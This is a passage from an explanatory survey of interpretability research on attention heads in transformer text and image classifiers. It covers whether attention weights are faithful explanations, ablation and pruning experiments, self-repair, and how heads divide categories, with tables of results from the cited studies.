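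In their example, a sentiment classifier labels a text containing the words "questionable" and "popular". Every method marks "questionable" as highly important, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input show that it counts against a positive label. Attention ranks "popular" first, whether averaged or maximized over heads, and no other method does. The researchers conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful explanations than attention weights. Their proofs cover only a single layer, but attention is harder to interpret in deeper models.

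### Better than random words?

A good score on a removal test can mislead, because damaging a text in any way may confuse a model. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) therefore compared each explanation with random words treated the same way. They prompted seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to classify 500 texts per dataset.

For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and removed the rest. They measured how much of the prediction remained:

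retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

In their example, a model calls "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78. It scores 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no words. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the 0.28 that the full text adds to the score, a retention of 79%. They then calculate retention for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. The win rate expected by chance is 50%.

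Deleting the other tokens leaves a short, odd string of words. Infilling replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, which keeps the length natural but may introduce new evidence. In the example, the same two words win 92% of the time with deletion and 44% with infill.

The table shows attention's win rates as percentages, first for deletion and then for infill. The sentence-pair task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

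| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
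| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

On short film reviews with deletion, attention beat gradients in all seven models, the opposite of what Serrano and Smith's results would suggest. The average win rate was 57% for attention, only a little better than chance, and 47% for gradients. Attention won partly because gradients did so badly. On several short reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked "a" highest and the adjectives low, and they lost to every random set.

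Basu and Chakraborty recommend gradients for classifying topics, but in their own deletion results, attention did better in six of the seven models. The two methods were usually closer together on long reviews.

The removal method mattered most for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill, while the gradient's stayed at about 83%. Deletion alone would have made attention look highly faithful there. This case is extreme, since the median gap between deletion and infill over the three datasets of short texts was 1.7 percentage points. On long reviews, infill often gave the higher figure, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that makes sense. The researchers advise reporting both figures and trusting a result more when they agree, as they do for Qwen 2.5 on sentence pairs.

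The win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. On short reviews, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 72.7% with one prompt and 43.4% with a shorter one. GPT-2 was right only 52% and 59% of the time with these prompts, so there may have been little decision-making for attention to explain.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful. They used a sentence-pair task in which human annotators had marked the words that justify each answer. In three models, they compared each explanation's overlap with those words to its win rate. The correlation was below 0.04 for both attention and gradients in every model, so an explanation that matched the annotators' choice was no more likely to be faithful. This result comes from a single task, though, and one of the three models, GPT-2, answered only about a third of the questions correctly, which is no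 better than guessing among three options.

### What remains open about single heads

ICE averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. Llama 3.1 has 1,024 heads, so if one of them put all its weight on "dull" and the others put none there, the word's average weight would be about 0.001. A poor win rate for the average is therefore no evidence against that head, and we can't tell from a good win rate which heads were responsible. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter had only one set of weights in the layer they tested, so their results don't separate useful heads from useless ones either.

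In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, BERT kept its accuracy when every head gave the forbidden words almost no weight, so an auditor can't show that a classifier ignores a word by checking that no head attends to it. A large weight in one head doesn't show that the classifier uses the word either, as attention sinks demonstrate.

*Order in the Court*, a 2021 comparison of explanation methods, mentions that Bastings and Filippova had asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when other measures of importance already exist. That is a fair objection when the goal is to explain a single decision. But the gradient and LIME scores in these studies rate how important words are to the model as a whole and don't show which head picked them up. To learn whether a classifier depends on a particular head, researchers have to intervene on that head.

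## What happens to a classifier when a head is removed?

Removing a head usually has very little effect. Researchers can switch off most heads in a fine-tuned BERT, one at a time, with hardly any change in accuracy, and switching off some heads improves it. But a head whose removal makes no difference may still contribute to the classification, because other heads can supply the same information. The measured loss also depends on what the researcher puts in the head's place.

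### What to put in a head's place

Every head adds a vector to each token's running total, so a researcher who removes a head has to decide what to add instead. The invented head added 1.1 units towards "negative" for "the film is dull". Suppose it adds 0.5 units when "fun" replaces "dull", and 0.7 units for the average review.

The simplest replacement is zero, which removes all 1.1 units, including the 0.5 that the head adds even to a favourable review. Training has adapted the later layers to that constant 0.5, so zeroing can harm the classifier for reasons unrelated to "dull".

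Zeroing can also make a useful head look harmful. Language models rescale their final vector to a standard length before computing an answer. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so the rescaling magnifies the other components' contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head most strongly supported the right answer. The rescaling magnified the other contributions on all of those tokens when they zeroed the head, and on 98.75% of them when they replaced the head's output with its average. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right answer's score, even though that head had been supporting the right answer.

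Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of texts. This keeps the part that is the same for every text and removes only what is particular to the text being classified. The result depends on which texts are averaged. If nine in ten are negative reviews, the average still contains much of the evidence for "negative", so the head will seem to matter less in negative reviews than it does.

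Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output it gives on another text. The model could have produced this vector, but the vector also carries content from the other text. If the original text is a negative review, an output from another negative review may change almost nothing, while one from a favourable review pushes the classifier's answer towards positive. The swap is easier to interpret when the two texts are closely matched, as in the sentences Tang and colleagues used about a delicious cake and a rotten one.

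Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. For one direction inside a model, let a be its value in the original text, b its value in a matched text of the opposite category, and m the midpoint between them. Forcing the value to v then gives a dose of

2(v − m)/(a − b)

A dose of 1 keeps the text's own signal, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the categories, and a dose of −1 replaces the text's signal with the opposite category's. The table applies these doses to the invented head.

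| Replacement | Units towards "negative" | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1 |
| Output from another negative review | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average over all reviews | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Output from the matched review with "fun" | 0.5 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2.7 |

Zeroing the head here removes its evidence and also pushes the classifier further towards "positive" than the favourable review would. Ahmad and colleagues found that the strength of the intervention from zeroing or averaging varies from text to text, so a single average loss can combine the effects of quite different interventions.

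A researcher can also leave the head's output in place and change only where the head attends. When Kovaleva and colleagues "disabled" a head, they gave every token the same weight. This can leave a useful head largely intact. In the six-token review, it would reduce the weight on "dull" only from 0.22 to 0.17, so the word would still contribute 0.83 units. Equal weights can also activate a head that normally contributes little. A head that puts most of its weight on [SEP], for example, would start passing on information from every word. The method therefore tests whether a head's learned attention pattern matters.

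*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight on chosen tokens to a value C and rescales the other weights in proportion. With C = 0.01 for "dull", the weight on [SEP] would rise from 0.61 to 0.77, and with C = 0.99 it would fall to 0.008. If accuracy falls at 0.01, the classifier relies on this head attending to the word. If accuracy rises at 0.99, more attention to the word would help. A fall at 0.99 is ambiguous, because the head has also lost information from the other tokens.

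### Removing heads from a finished model

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model and in a BERT fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate. The part of the translation model that reads the English text has 96 heads. Removing one significantly changed the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, in only eight cases, and in four of those the score improved. Most of BERT's heads also made little difference when removed individually.

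They then removed all but the best head, one layer at a time. In BERT, accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, and the change was not significant in any layer. In the translation model, quality also held up with one head in most layers, but it fell significantly in a few. By far the largest loss was in the last layer that brings information from the English text into the French translation, where BLEU fell by 13.56 points from 36.05. This shows that the layer needs several heads, but not what information any of them passes on.

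To remove heads from the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed an order. They multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and scored the head by

importance = average of |∂loss/∂ξ|

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" ranks attention heads by how sensitive the model's error is to a small change in ξ, a factor that multiplies each head's output. When the least important heads were removed first, about 20% of a translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could go before performance dropped sharply. In a BERT fine-tuned on the sentiment of film reviews, up to 60% could be removed, or about 86 of the 144.

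Most heads can be removed one at a time without reducing accuracy, but they can't all be removed together. Suppose two heads each add 1 unit towards "negative", and "negative" wins by 1.5 units. It still wins by 0.5 if one head is removed, but loses by 0.5 if both are. Testing each head separately would show no loss of accuracy, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them. Measuring the change in the category's score would reveal more than counting correct answers, because the score can fall without changing the answer.

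Kovaleva and colleagues found that in each of their seven tasks, including film-review sentiment, BERT scored higher when the attention of certain heads was flattened. The largest gain from flattening a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points for rating sentence similarity to 1.2 for recognising paraphrases. Flattening all 12 heads in the first layer raised the score by 3.2 points on a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, where the fine-tuned model's accuracy had been only 64.6%. On two other sentence-pair tasks, flattening a whole layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.2 points.

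The best of 144 attempts will look good partly by luck, and the researchers report no significance tests for these gains. Luck can't explain all of the gains, since on two tasks disabling a random head also helped on average. The gains show that some learned attention patterns were useless or harmful for the task, but not that the heads' outputs were, because the disabled heads still passed on an average of the text.

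Attention maps did not reliably show which heads mattered. The classifiers relied on the two heads that link repeated words across a pair of sentences, but not on the two that link events to their participants, whose maps are just as easy to read.

### The heads that survive pruning

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found stronger evidence that heads with a clear role are useful. They studied models that translate from English, each with 48 heads in the part that reads the English text. They first estimated each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output score among the components that produced it. They then looked for roles, mainly among the heads that ranked highest, and found three:

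- Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads pick out a grammatical relation, such as a verb's object, clearly better than a rule based on distance.
- One head in the first layer attends to rare words. In the model trained on subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66% of sentences, leaving out those with only very common words.

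To see which heads the model could do without, they gave each one a gate and continued training with the objective

translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. The researchers trained only the part of the model that reads English and froze the rest, so that the frozen part could not take over the work of the removed heads. On a standard English-to-Russian dataset, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 of the 48 heads. On subtitles, it stayed within 0.25 BLEU with four.

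The specialised heads were removed last. With 17 heads left in the subtitle model, every role the researchers had identified was still present. This suggests that neat attention patterns often reflect useful work, at least in translation. The evidence is weaker because the researchers looked for roles mainly among heads already ranked as important, and unimportant heads may have neat patterns too.

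Continued training also changed the remaining heads. As the number of heads shrank, some positional heads began to track grammar as well, so a remaining head may have taken over a removed head's function. This probably explains much of the difference between the two pruning studies' results. Michel and colleagues measured how many heads a finished model can lose without further training, while Voita and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt and measured how few the model needs.

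Heads that can be removed after training may still help a model to learn. Voita and colleagues pruned one full translation model from 144 heads to 26, which reduced its BLEU score from 29.6 to 28.9. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.4. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that nearly all heads were about equally important during the first two passes through the training data, and that some became dispensable only later.

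### Compensation without a backup

A model can make up for a missing head without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer in a language model increased the effect of another. This makes it harder to say whether the component responsible for an answer is the one that normally produces it or the ones that produce it after the first is gone.

Rushing and Nanda measured such "self-repair" for individual heads by comparing how much a head directly adds to the right answer's score with how much the score falls when they replace the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads, across several families of language models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, though sometimes the score rose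 above its original level. Rescaling the final vector possibly accounted for 30% of the repair.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent repair after a head is removed comes from components that were already opposing the head, not from backups that switch on. Suppose one head adds 1 unit towards "negative", and a later component responds by subtracting 0.4, leaving a total of 0.6. Without the first head, the later component has nothing to respond to, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1. The difference of 0.4 looks like repair, but the later component has only stopped subtracting.

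They tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, which classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons in the feed-forward networks carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose on these neurons and measured how much other directions, further along in the model, contributed to the answer. A backup that switches on should do little until the signal falls below some level, and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line:

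contribution = own part + γ × dose

The slope γ is negative for a "counterweight", which opposes the original signal, and positive for a "relay", which reinforces it. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). In GPT-2 small, on a name-completion task where earlier researchers had described backup heads, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

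This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but it covers only one classification task and mostly neurons and other small parts of the model. The researchers also chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

A small loss in performance can mean that the head had no effect, that another head duplicated its work, or that removing it also disabled heads that counteracted it. A large loss is hard to interpret too. Removing a previous-token head would disable any induction heads that rely on it, and a classifier might then fail to copy labels from the examples in its prompt. The removed head would seem to handle labels, although it only recorded which token came before.

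### Attention and effect in translation models

Maka and colleagues compared the heads that attend to a relation with the heads whose attention affects accuracy. They tested four language models, with one to nine billion parameters, on translations that depend on earlier sentences. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model must choose between "er", "sie" and "es" according to the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. The test resembles classification because the model assigns probabilities to several versions of a translation and is correct if the right one gets the highest.

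They examined up to ten relations per head, such as the attention from the German pronoun to the noun it stands for. For each head and relation, they recorded the average attention weight, then set the weight to 0.99 and measured the change in accuracy. They also calculated a gradient score, which uses the model's mistakes to estimate how much increasing the weight would help.

The table shows how each measure correlates with the change in accuracy, first over all pairs and then over only the pairs where accuracy rose.

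| Model and test | Attention, all pairs | Gradient, all pairs | Attention, accuracy rose | Gradient, accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5, German pronouns | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5, French pronouns | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5, omitted verbs in German | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
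| Gemma 3, German pronouns | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Across all pairs, average attention is almost uncorrelated with the change in accuracy. This is partly expected, because a head that already gives a noun 0.95 of its weight would gain little from giving it 0.99. The correlation therefore measures whether more attention would help, not whether the existing attention is needed.

Maka and colleagues chose two heads in EuroLLM 1.7B that attended strongly to a relation between words, and varied the attention weight on that relation from 0.01 to 0.99. One head attends from the translated pronoun to the original English one. Accuracy on German pronouns is normally 84.8%, and it stayed within the margin of error of 0.8 points even with almost no weight on the English pronoun. The other head, tested on omitted verbs, gave a similar result. The researchers suspect redundancy, since a head in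 the next layer attends to nearly the same relation. Changing that head at the same time would test this.

Changing the attention of other heads did affect accuracy. When the same model had only one earlier sentence as context, forcing one head to attend from the pronoun to the noun raised accuracy by 3.0 points from 83.1%. Training that head to attend there more raised accuracy by 2.25 points, with little effect on general translation quality. The head could evidently use more information from the noun than it usually received, and an attention map would not have shown this.

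The researchers estimate that testing every head and relation in the nine-billion-parameter model would take 5,824 hours of GPU time for the German pronoun test alone. Using the gradient score to select the most promising 3% for testing cuts this to 175 hours.

If a head in a sentiment classifier attends to "dull", "tedious" and "plodding", it is reasonable to suspect that it helps detect unfavourable reviews. Mean ablation tests whether the classifier depends on the head when all the others are working. Lowering the head's attention weights on those words tests whether the classifier depends on the head attending to them. Removing the head along with others that have similar attention maps can reveal duplicates, and removing every other head shows which categories the classifier can still identify with this one alone. Even if performance clearly fell in all of these tests, a researcher would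 still have to change the text to find out whether the head responds to the words' meaning, rarity or position.

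## Does the same head serve several categories?

A single head can serve many categories. In a six-layer BERT that sorts sentences into 64 categories, on average each head in the last layer signals about 21 categories, and about four heads signal each category. Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) obtained these figures in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* by disconnecting every head but one and checking which categories still produced a strong signal.

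### One head at a time

The sentences come from the FewRel dataset. Each mentions two people or things, and the category is the relation between them, such as "father" or "director". Tzach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on this task and froze its weights. They cut the model off just after the attention step of the last layer, where each of the 12 heads produces 64 numbers. They connected all 768 numbers to a new output layer with one output per category and trained only that layer. With all 12 heads connected, the model's accuracy was 0.64.

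They then silenced 11 heads, ran the validation sentences through the model, and averaged each output over the sentences of each category. This gave a table with a row and a column for every category, and they divided every entry by the largest. The table below is an invented example with three categories.

| Sentences about | "Father" output | "Director" output | "Composer" output |
|---|---|---|---|
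| Fathers | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Directors | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Composers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The researchers counted a head as signaling a category if the category's output averaged above 0.6 on sentences about that category. This head therefore signals "father" and "director" but not "composer". The 0.65 is a stray signal, because sentences about directors also produce a strong "composer" output.

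The next table gives the real results for the last layer.

| Head | Categories signalled | Stray signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 3 |
| 2 | 29 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 33 | 10 |
| 5 | 21 | 3 |
| 6 | 22 | 4 |
| 7 | 23 | 2 |
| 8 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 22 |
| 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 27 | 3 |
| Average | 20.7 | 5.9 |

Most heads have few stray signals, so the categories they signal usually stay separate. Head 10 is an exception, with twice as many stray signals as categories.

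The second column adds up to 248 head-category pairs, an average of about 3.9 heads for each of the 64 categories. This overlap may help explain why classifiers often keep their accuracy when they lose a head, since other heads can signal the same category.

The number of heads varies a lot between categories. In a version of the model pre-trained on less text, Tzach and colleagues found that categories with more heads tended to have higher accuracy. The extra heads may make a category easier to recognise, or more heads may pick up a category because it is already easy.

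The researchers repeated the test in earlier layers, each time with a new output layer. The fourth column below follows from the third.

| Layer | Accuracy with all heads | Categories per head | Heads per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 20.7 | 3.9 |

The number of categories per head triples between layers 2 and 6, with most of the increase in the last two layers, but accuracy rises by only nine percentage points. The heads in layer 2 must therefore already hold, as a group, much of the information needed for classification, even though few categories pass the threshold in any one head.

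The output layer is new, so the test shows what information a head's output contains, which may be more than the original classifier uses. Tzach and colleagues also report using validation sentences both to train this layer and to fill in the tables, which could inflate the counts.

### A looser criterion

The threshold of 0.6 is relative to the head's strongest entry, so a head can gain categories when its strongest one gets weaker. If the "father" entry in the invented table were 0.80 instead of 1.00, the researchers would divide every entry by 0.80. "Composer" would rise from 0.50 to 0.63 and pass, although the head would be no better at recognising composers. In the original table, "composer" doesn't count as one of the head's categories, even though it is the strongest output for sentences about composers and the head would probably classify many of them correctly.

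In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, used a much looser criterion, counting a category as recognised if the model classified at least one of its sentences correctly. They tested groups of "units", the individual numbers in the heads' outputs, again on FewRel. With 64 units, as many as one head has, the model recognised about 62 of the 64 categories.

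Their BERT was pre-trained on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, while the BERT that gave the figure of 20.7 was pre-trained on all of Wikipedia. Less pre-training is unlikely to make a head recognise more categories, so the criterion probably explains most of the difference.

One correct answer per category is easy to get by chance. FewRel has 70 test sentences per category, so random guessing among 64 categories would get at least one right in about 43 of them. Neural networks don't spread their predictions so evenly, however. When Rosner and colleagues tried small groups of units in an untrained BERT, the model predicted only about two categories, whatever the sentence. Training clearly does spread information about many categories over the units, but a count of 62 doesn't mean that one head can classify nearly everything well.

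Even a single unit recognised about 4.5 categories, with an average accuracy of 0.36 on those categories. This is possible because each output is a linear function of the unit's value x. Suppose the outputs for three categories are −2x, 1 and 2x. The first is largest when x is below −0.5, the second when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the third when x is above 0.5. One unit can therefore distinguish all three categories if training puts their sentences in different ranges of x.

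The stricter criterion is based on how strong a head's average signal is, and the looser one on whether a group of units ever produces the right answer. Neither gives the true number of categories. A graph of each category's accuracy with one head connected would be more informative than either count.

### Whole heads and random units

Rosner and colleagues also ran the test on BERT's pre-training task, in which the model fills in missing tokens. Here each token in the vocabulary is a category, and the validation texts contain 28,273 different tokens. The table shows how many of these the model predicted correctly at least once, and its average accuracy on them.

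| Heads connected | Tokens recognised | Accuracy on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 |

Two heads together recognise more than 7,014 tokens, the total they would reach separately if they had no tokens in common. Tested one at a time, the 12 heads recognised 13,243 different tokens between them. With all heads connected, the model recognised about 10,000 tokens that no head could recognise alone. Similarly, the heads could jointly signal a category that is missing from every head's list.

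The researchers then replaced the 64 units of one head with units chosen at random from all 12 heads, and the number of recognised tokens hardly changed. A group of units that share no attention map therefore carries about as much information as a real head, which is a problem for describing a classifier head by head.

It would be too early to stop analysing heads, though. All 64 units in a head use the same attention weights, so the head is still the natural level at which to ask where information comes from. The comparison also measures how many tokens a group recognises, not whether the tokens in a real head's list have more in common than those in a random group's. Rosner and colleagues report it for pre-training, not for FewRel.

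One could repeat the FewRel test on random groups of 64 units, with the threshold of 0.6. Each group would contain five or six units from each head, so the groups should be fairly similar. If they all signalled about 20 categories, while real heads ranged from 7 to 33, the boundaries between heads would matter. If the random groups varied as much as the real heads, the differences between heads would look less meaningful.

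### Do a head's categories belong together?

The list of 33 categories for one BERT head would be easier to interpret if the categories were all about families or all about films. Tzach and colleagues don't report whether the categories in a list are related. The best evidence on whether they are comes from an image classifier.

In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with seven layers of four heads that sorts small pictures into 100 categories. The dataset's creators had arranged these categories in 20 groups of five, such as five kinds of tree. The researchers tested every unit separately and counted how many of each head's 64 units signalled each category. They assigned a category to a head if at least twice as many units signalled it in that head as in any other.

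In the last layer, 74 of the 100 categories met this condition, and they tended to fall into the dataset's groups. The table shows how many groups each head nearly or completely covered. The last column gives the number expected if the head's categories were chosen at random. This number comes from the formula for drawing without replacement, which agrees closely with 50,000 random draws Koresh and colleagues made for similar numbers of categories.

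| Head | Categories assigned | Groups with four or five categories | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 21 | 2 | 0.13 |

This is far more clustering than chance would produce. But categories in the same group often look alike, so the heads may be responding to shapes and colours rather than to what the pictures mean. The same problem would arise with text, where "director" and "composer" could cluster because both relations occur in sentences with the word "film".

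Koresh and colleagues found similar specialisation in a flower classifier, where 68 of the 102 categories had a dominant head. On a dataset with only ten categories, no category had one. Heads may specialise by category only when there are many categories. If so, a two-category sentiment classifier would be a poor place to look for this kind of specialisation.

One dominant head per category is compatible with 3.9 heads per category in BERT, because the two studies measure different things. Four heads could all signal "father", for example, with one using far more units than the others. The result for pictures is fairly robust, since about 70 categories had a dominant head whether the researchers required it to have 1.5 or 2.5 times as many units as any other head. In the preceding layer, only 39 categories met the original condition, and one head was dominant for 26 of them.

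The evidence for topics in text is weaker. *A Deep Dive into Multi-Head Attention and Multi-Aspect Embedding* (Teimouri, Kanerva and Ginter, 2025) examines a language model that turns documents into vectors for search. The researchers had GPT-4o assign topics to 4,000 web documents, then compared those topics with the output of each of the 32 heads in the model's last layer. They saw no clear topic signal in any head. The outputs mainly reflected the model's design, in which heads share keys and values in groups of four, and the heads in each group behaved alike.

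Teimouri and colleagues did find a topic signal when they cut the model's final vector into 32 equal slices. For example, slice 10 responded only to documents about politics and international conflict. They treat this as evidence that heads specialise, but acknowledge that a slice may not correspond to a head. Before producing the final vector, the model mixes the heads' outputs with each other and with information from earlier layers, so slice 10 may contain very little from head 10.

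The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict which head a vector came from. It was right 96% of the time for the raw head outputs, compared with 3% for random guessing. So the heads' outputs differ, but the differences could be unrelated to topics.

The lack of a topic signal in the raw outputs isn't strong evidence against topic heads either. Teimouri and colleagues compared vectors directly, without training an output layer to detect topics. Even the model's full vector was closest to GPT-4o's chosen topic in only 31% of documents. A test like the one on FewRel might reveal topics that this comparison missed.

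### Separate attention for each category

The question does not arise for some classifiers, because they have separate attention weights for every category. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) proposed such a design in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. Their model reads the summary of a patient's hospital stay and chooses from 8,922 codes for diagnoses and procedures. A summary has about 1,500 words and 16 codes on average, and the evidence for each code may be in a different part of the text.

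The model first computes a vector h for every position in the text, each based on a window of ten words. Every code has its own learned vector u. With the position vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix H, the attention weights for that code are

softmax(Hu)

The model averages the position vectors in these proportions and takes the dot product of the result with a second vector β, which is also specific to that code. It then adds a constant and converts the score into a probability. A position with vector h and attention weight α therefore contributes α(β·h) to the code's score. This contribution can still be negative, but the attention weight clearly belongs to that one code.

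The design also raised the F1 score to 0.54, from 0.42 for a similar network that takes the maximum over all positions instead of using attention.

To check the explanations, a physician read the most attended snippet for each of 100 predicted codes, along with snippets chosen by other methods. The physician rated 46 of the attention snippets informative and 22 highly informative. Snippets chosen for their similarity to the code's official description did about equally well, with 48 and 20, although Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where no words matched. These ratings measure plausibility and come from one physician.

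The model computes 8,922 sets of weights for every patient, one per code, although only about 16 codes apply. Each set must add up to 1, so most of them highlight text for a diagnosis the patient doesn't have. A set is worth reading only if the model also predicts its code.

According to *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), variants of this design are the most common in automated medical coding, although some researchers doubt whether their explanations are valid. The models in *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) replace this design with a more standard form of attention, which is meant to make them more stable. That study's explanations combine attention weights with gradients.

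### Why heads divide the work

BERT's training does not specify which categories each head should signal. All the heads in a layer have the same structure, and if they also started with the same weights, training without randomness would keep them identical. Rosner and colleagues point out that the random starting weights break this symmetry. Physicists call such a process spontaneous symmetry breaking, because nothing in the problem favours one outcome over another.

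Random starting weights allow the heads to differ, and *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why differing helps. In the paper's model, one token in each text carries a signal and the others are noise. Each head scores the tokens using a single learned vector, and the model averages the heads' outputs to retrieve the token with the signal.

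Suppose the signal is positive in half the texts and negative in the other half. A head gives the important token a score of 3 when the signal is positive and −3 when it is negative, and it always gives the nine other tokens a score of 0. After the softmax, the important token gets a weight of 0.69 in the first case and less than 0.01 in the second. No single head of this kind can give the important token a large weight in both cases, because raising one score lowers the other, and adding an identical head doesn't help.

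A second head that prefers the negative signal does help, because the average weight on the important token is then 0.35 in every text. The average squared distance from the ideal weight of 1 falls from 0.54 with two identical heads to 0.43 with two opposite ones. Training reduces this kind of error, so it leads the heads to prefer different signals.

Sagitova and colleagues found that the heads first move together towards the part of the signal that is the same in every text, and split only later. In a simulation with vectors of 10,000 numbers, the split took about ten times as long as the shared phase. When the signal has several varying parts, the heads learn the strongest first and the weakest last.

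With ordinary softmax, each head tracks a mixture of these parts. If there are two parts, four heads learn the four combinations of positive and negative. In a test with handwritten digits, every softmax head learned a blend of several digits. Real classifiers may develop shared heads for a similar reason, since it can be efficient for each head to respond to a combination of features that several categories share.

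The mixtures depend partly on the softmax. With ordinary softmax, heads that don't match the signal still contribute, which adds noise. The researchers also tried a version that divides each head's weights by a total taken over all the heads, so that a head with nothing to contribute to a text can have little effect. In this version, each head tended to learn one part of the signal, and in the digits test the heads learned clearly distinct digits.

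The amount of training data matters too. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models from scratch on datasets of different sizes and measured how many grammatical links the best head could recover from its attention weights. This ability appeared quite suddenly, at about the dataset size where the models' errors dropped.

In their mathematical model, heads can also differ without having learned different features when there is little data and only a weak penalty on large weights. The heads then differ because they fit accidental patterns in the training texts, which doesn't help them on new texts. Chance could likewise explain part of the difference between two heads' lists of categories. Fine-tuning the classifier again, with new starting weights and a different sample of texts, would show whether the same categories share a head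 again.

Both theories describe a single attention layer that has no feed-forward networks or residual stream and retrieves a token rather than choosing a category. They explain why heads might divide work within a layer, but not why BERT's heads signal so many more categories in layer 6 than in layer 2.

### From shared categories to shared words

The tests on FewRel and on pictures measure heads' outputs, not where they attend. If a head signals both "father" and "director", it might attend to the same word in both kinds of sentence, such as "by" or "of". It might instead attend to "son" in one and "film" in the other, and so may be doing two unrelated jobs. Or it might attend to the full stop each time and pick up information that earlier layers stored there.

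The last possibility is realistic, since Halevi and colleagues found many late BERT heads attending to full stops and commas. In the image classifier, Koresh and colleagues found that the attention output of the head that recognised a picture resembled the picture in only a small fraction of cases.

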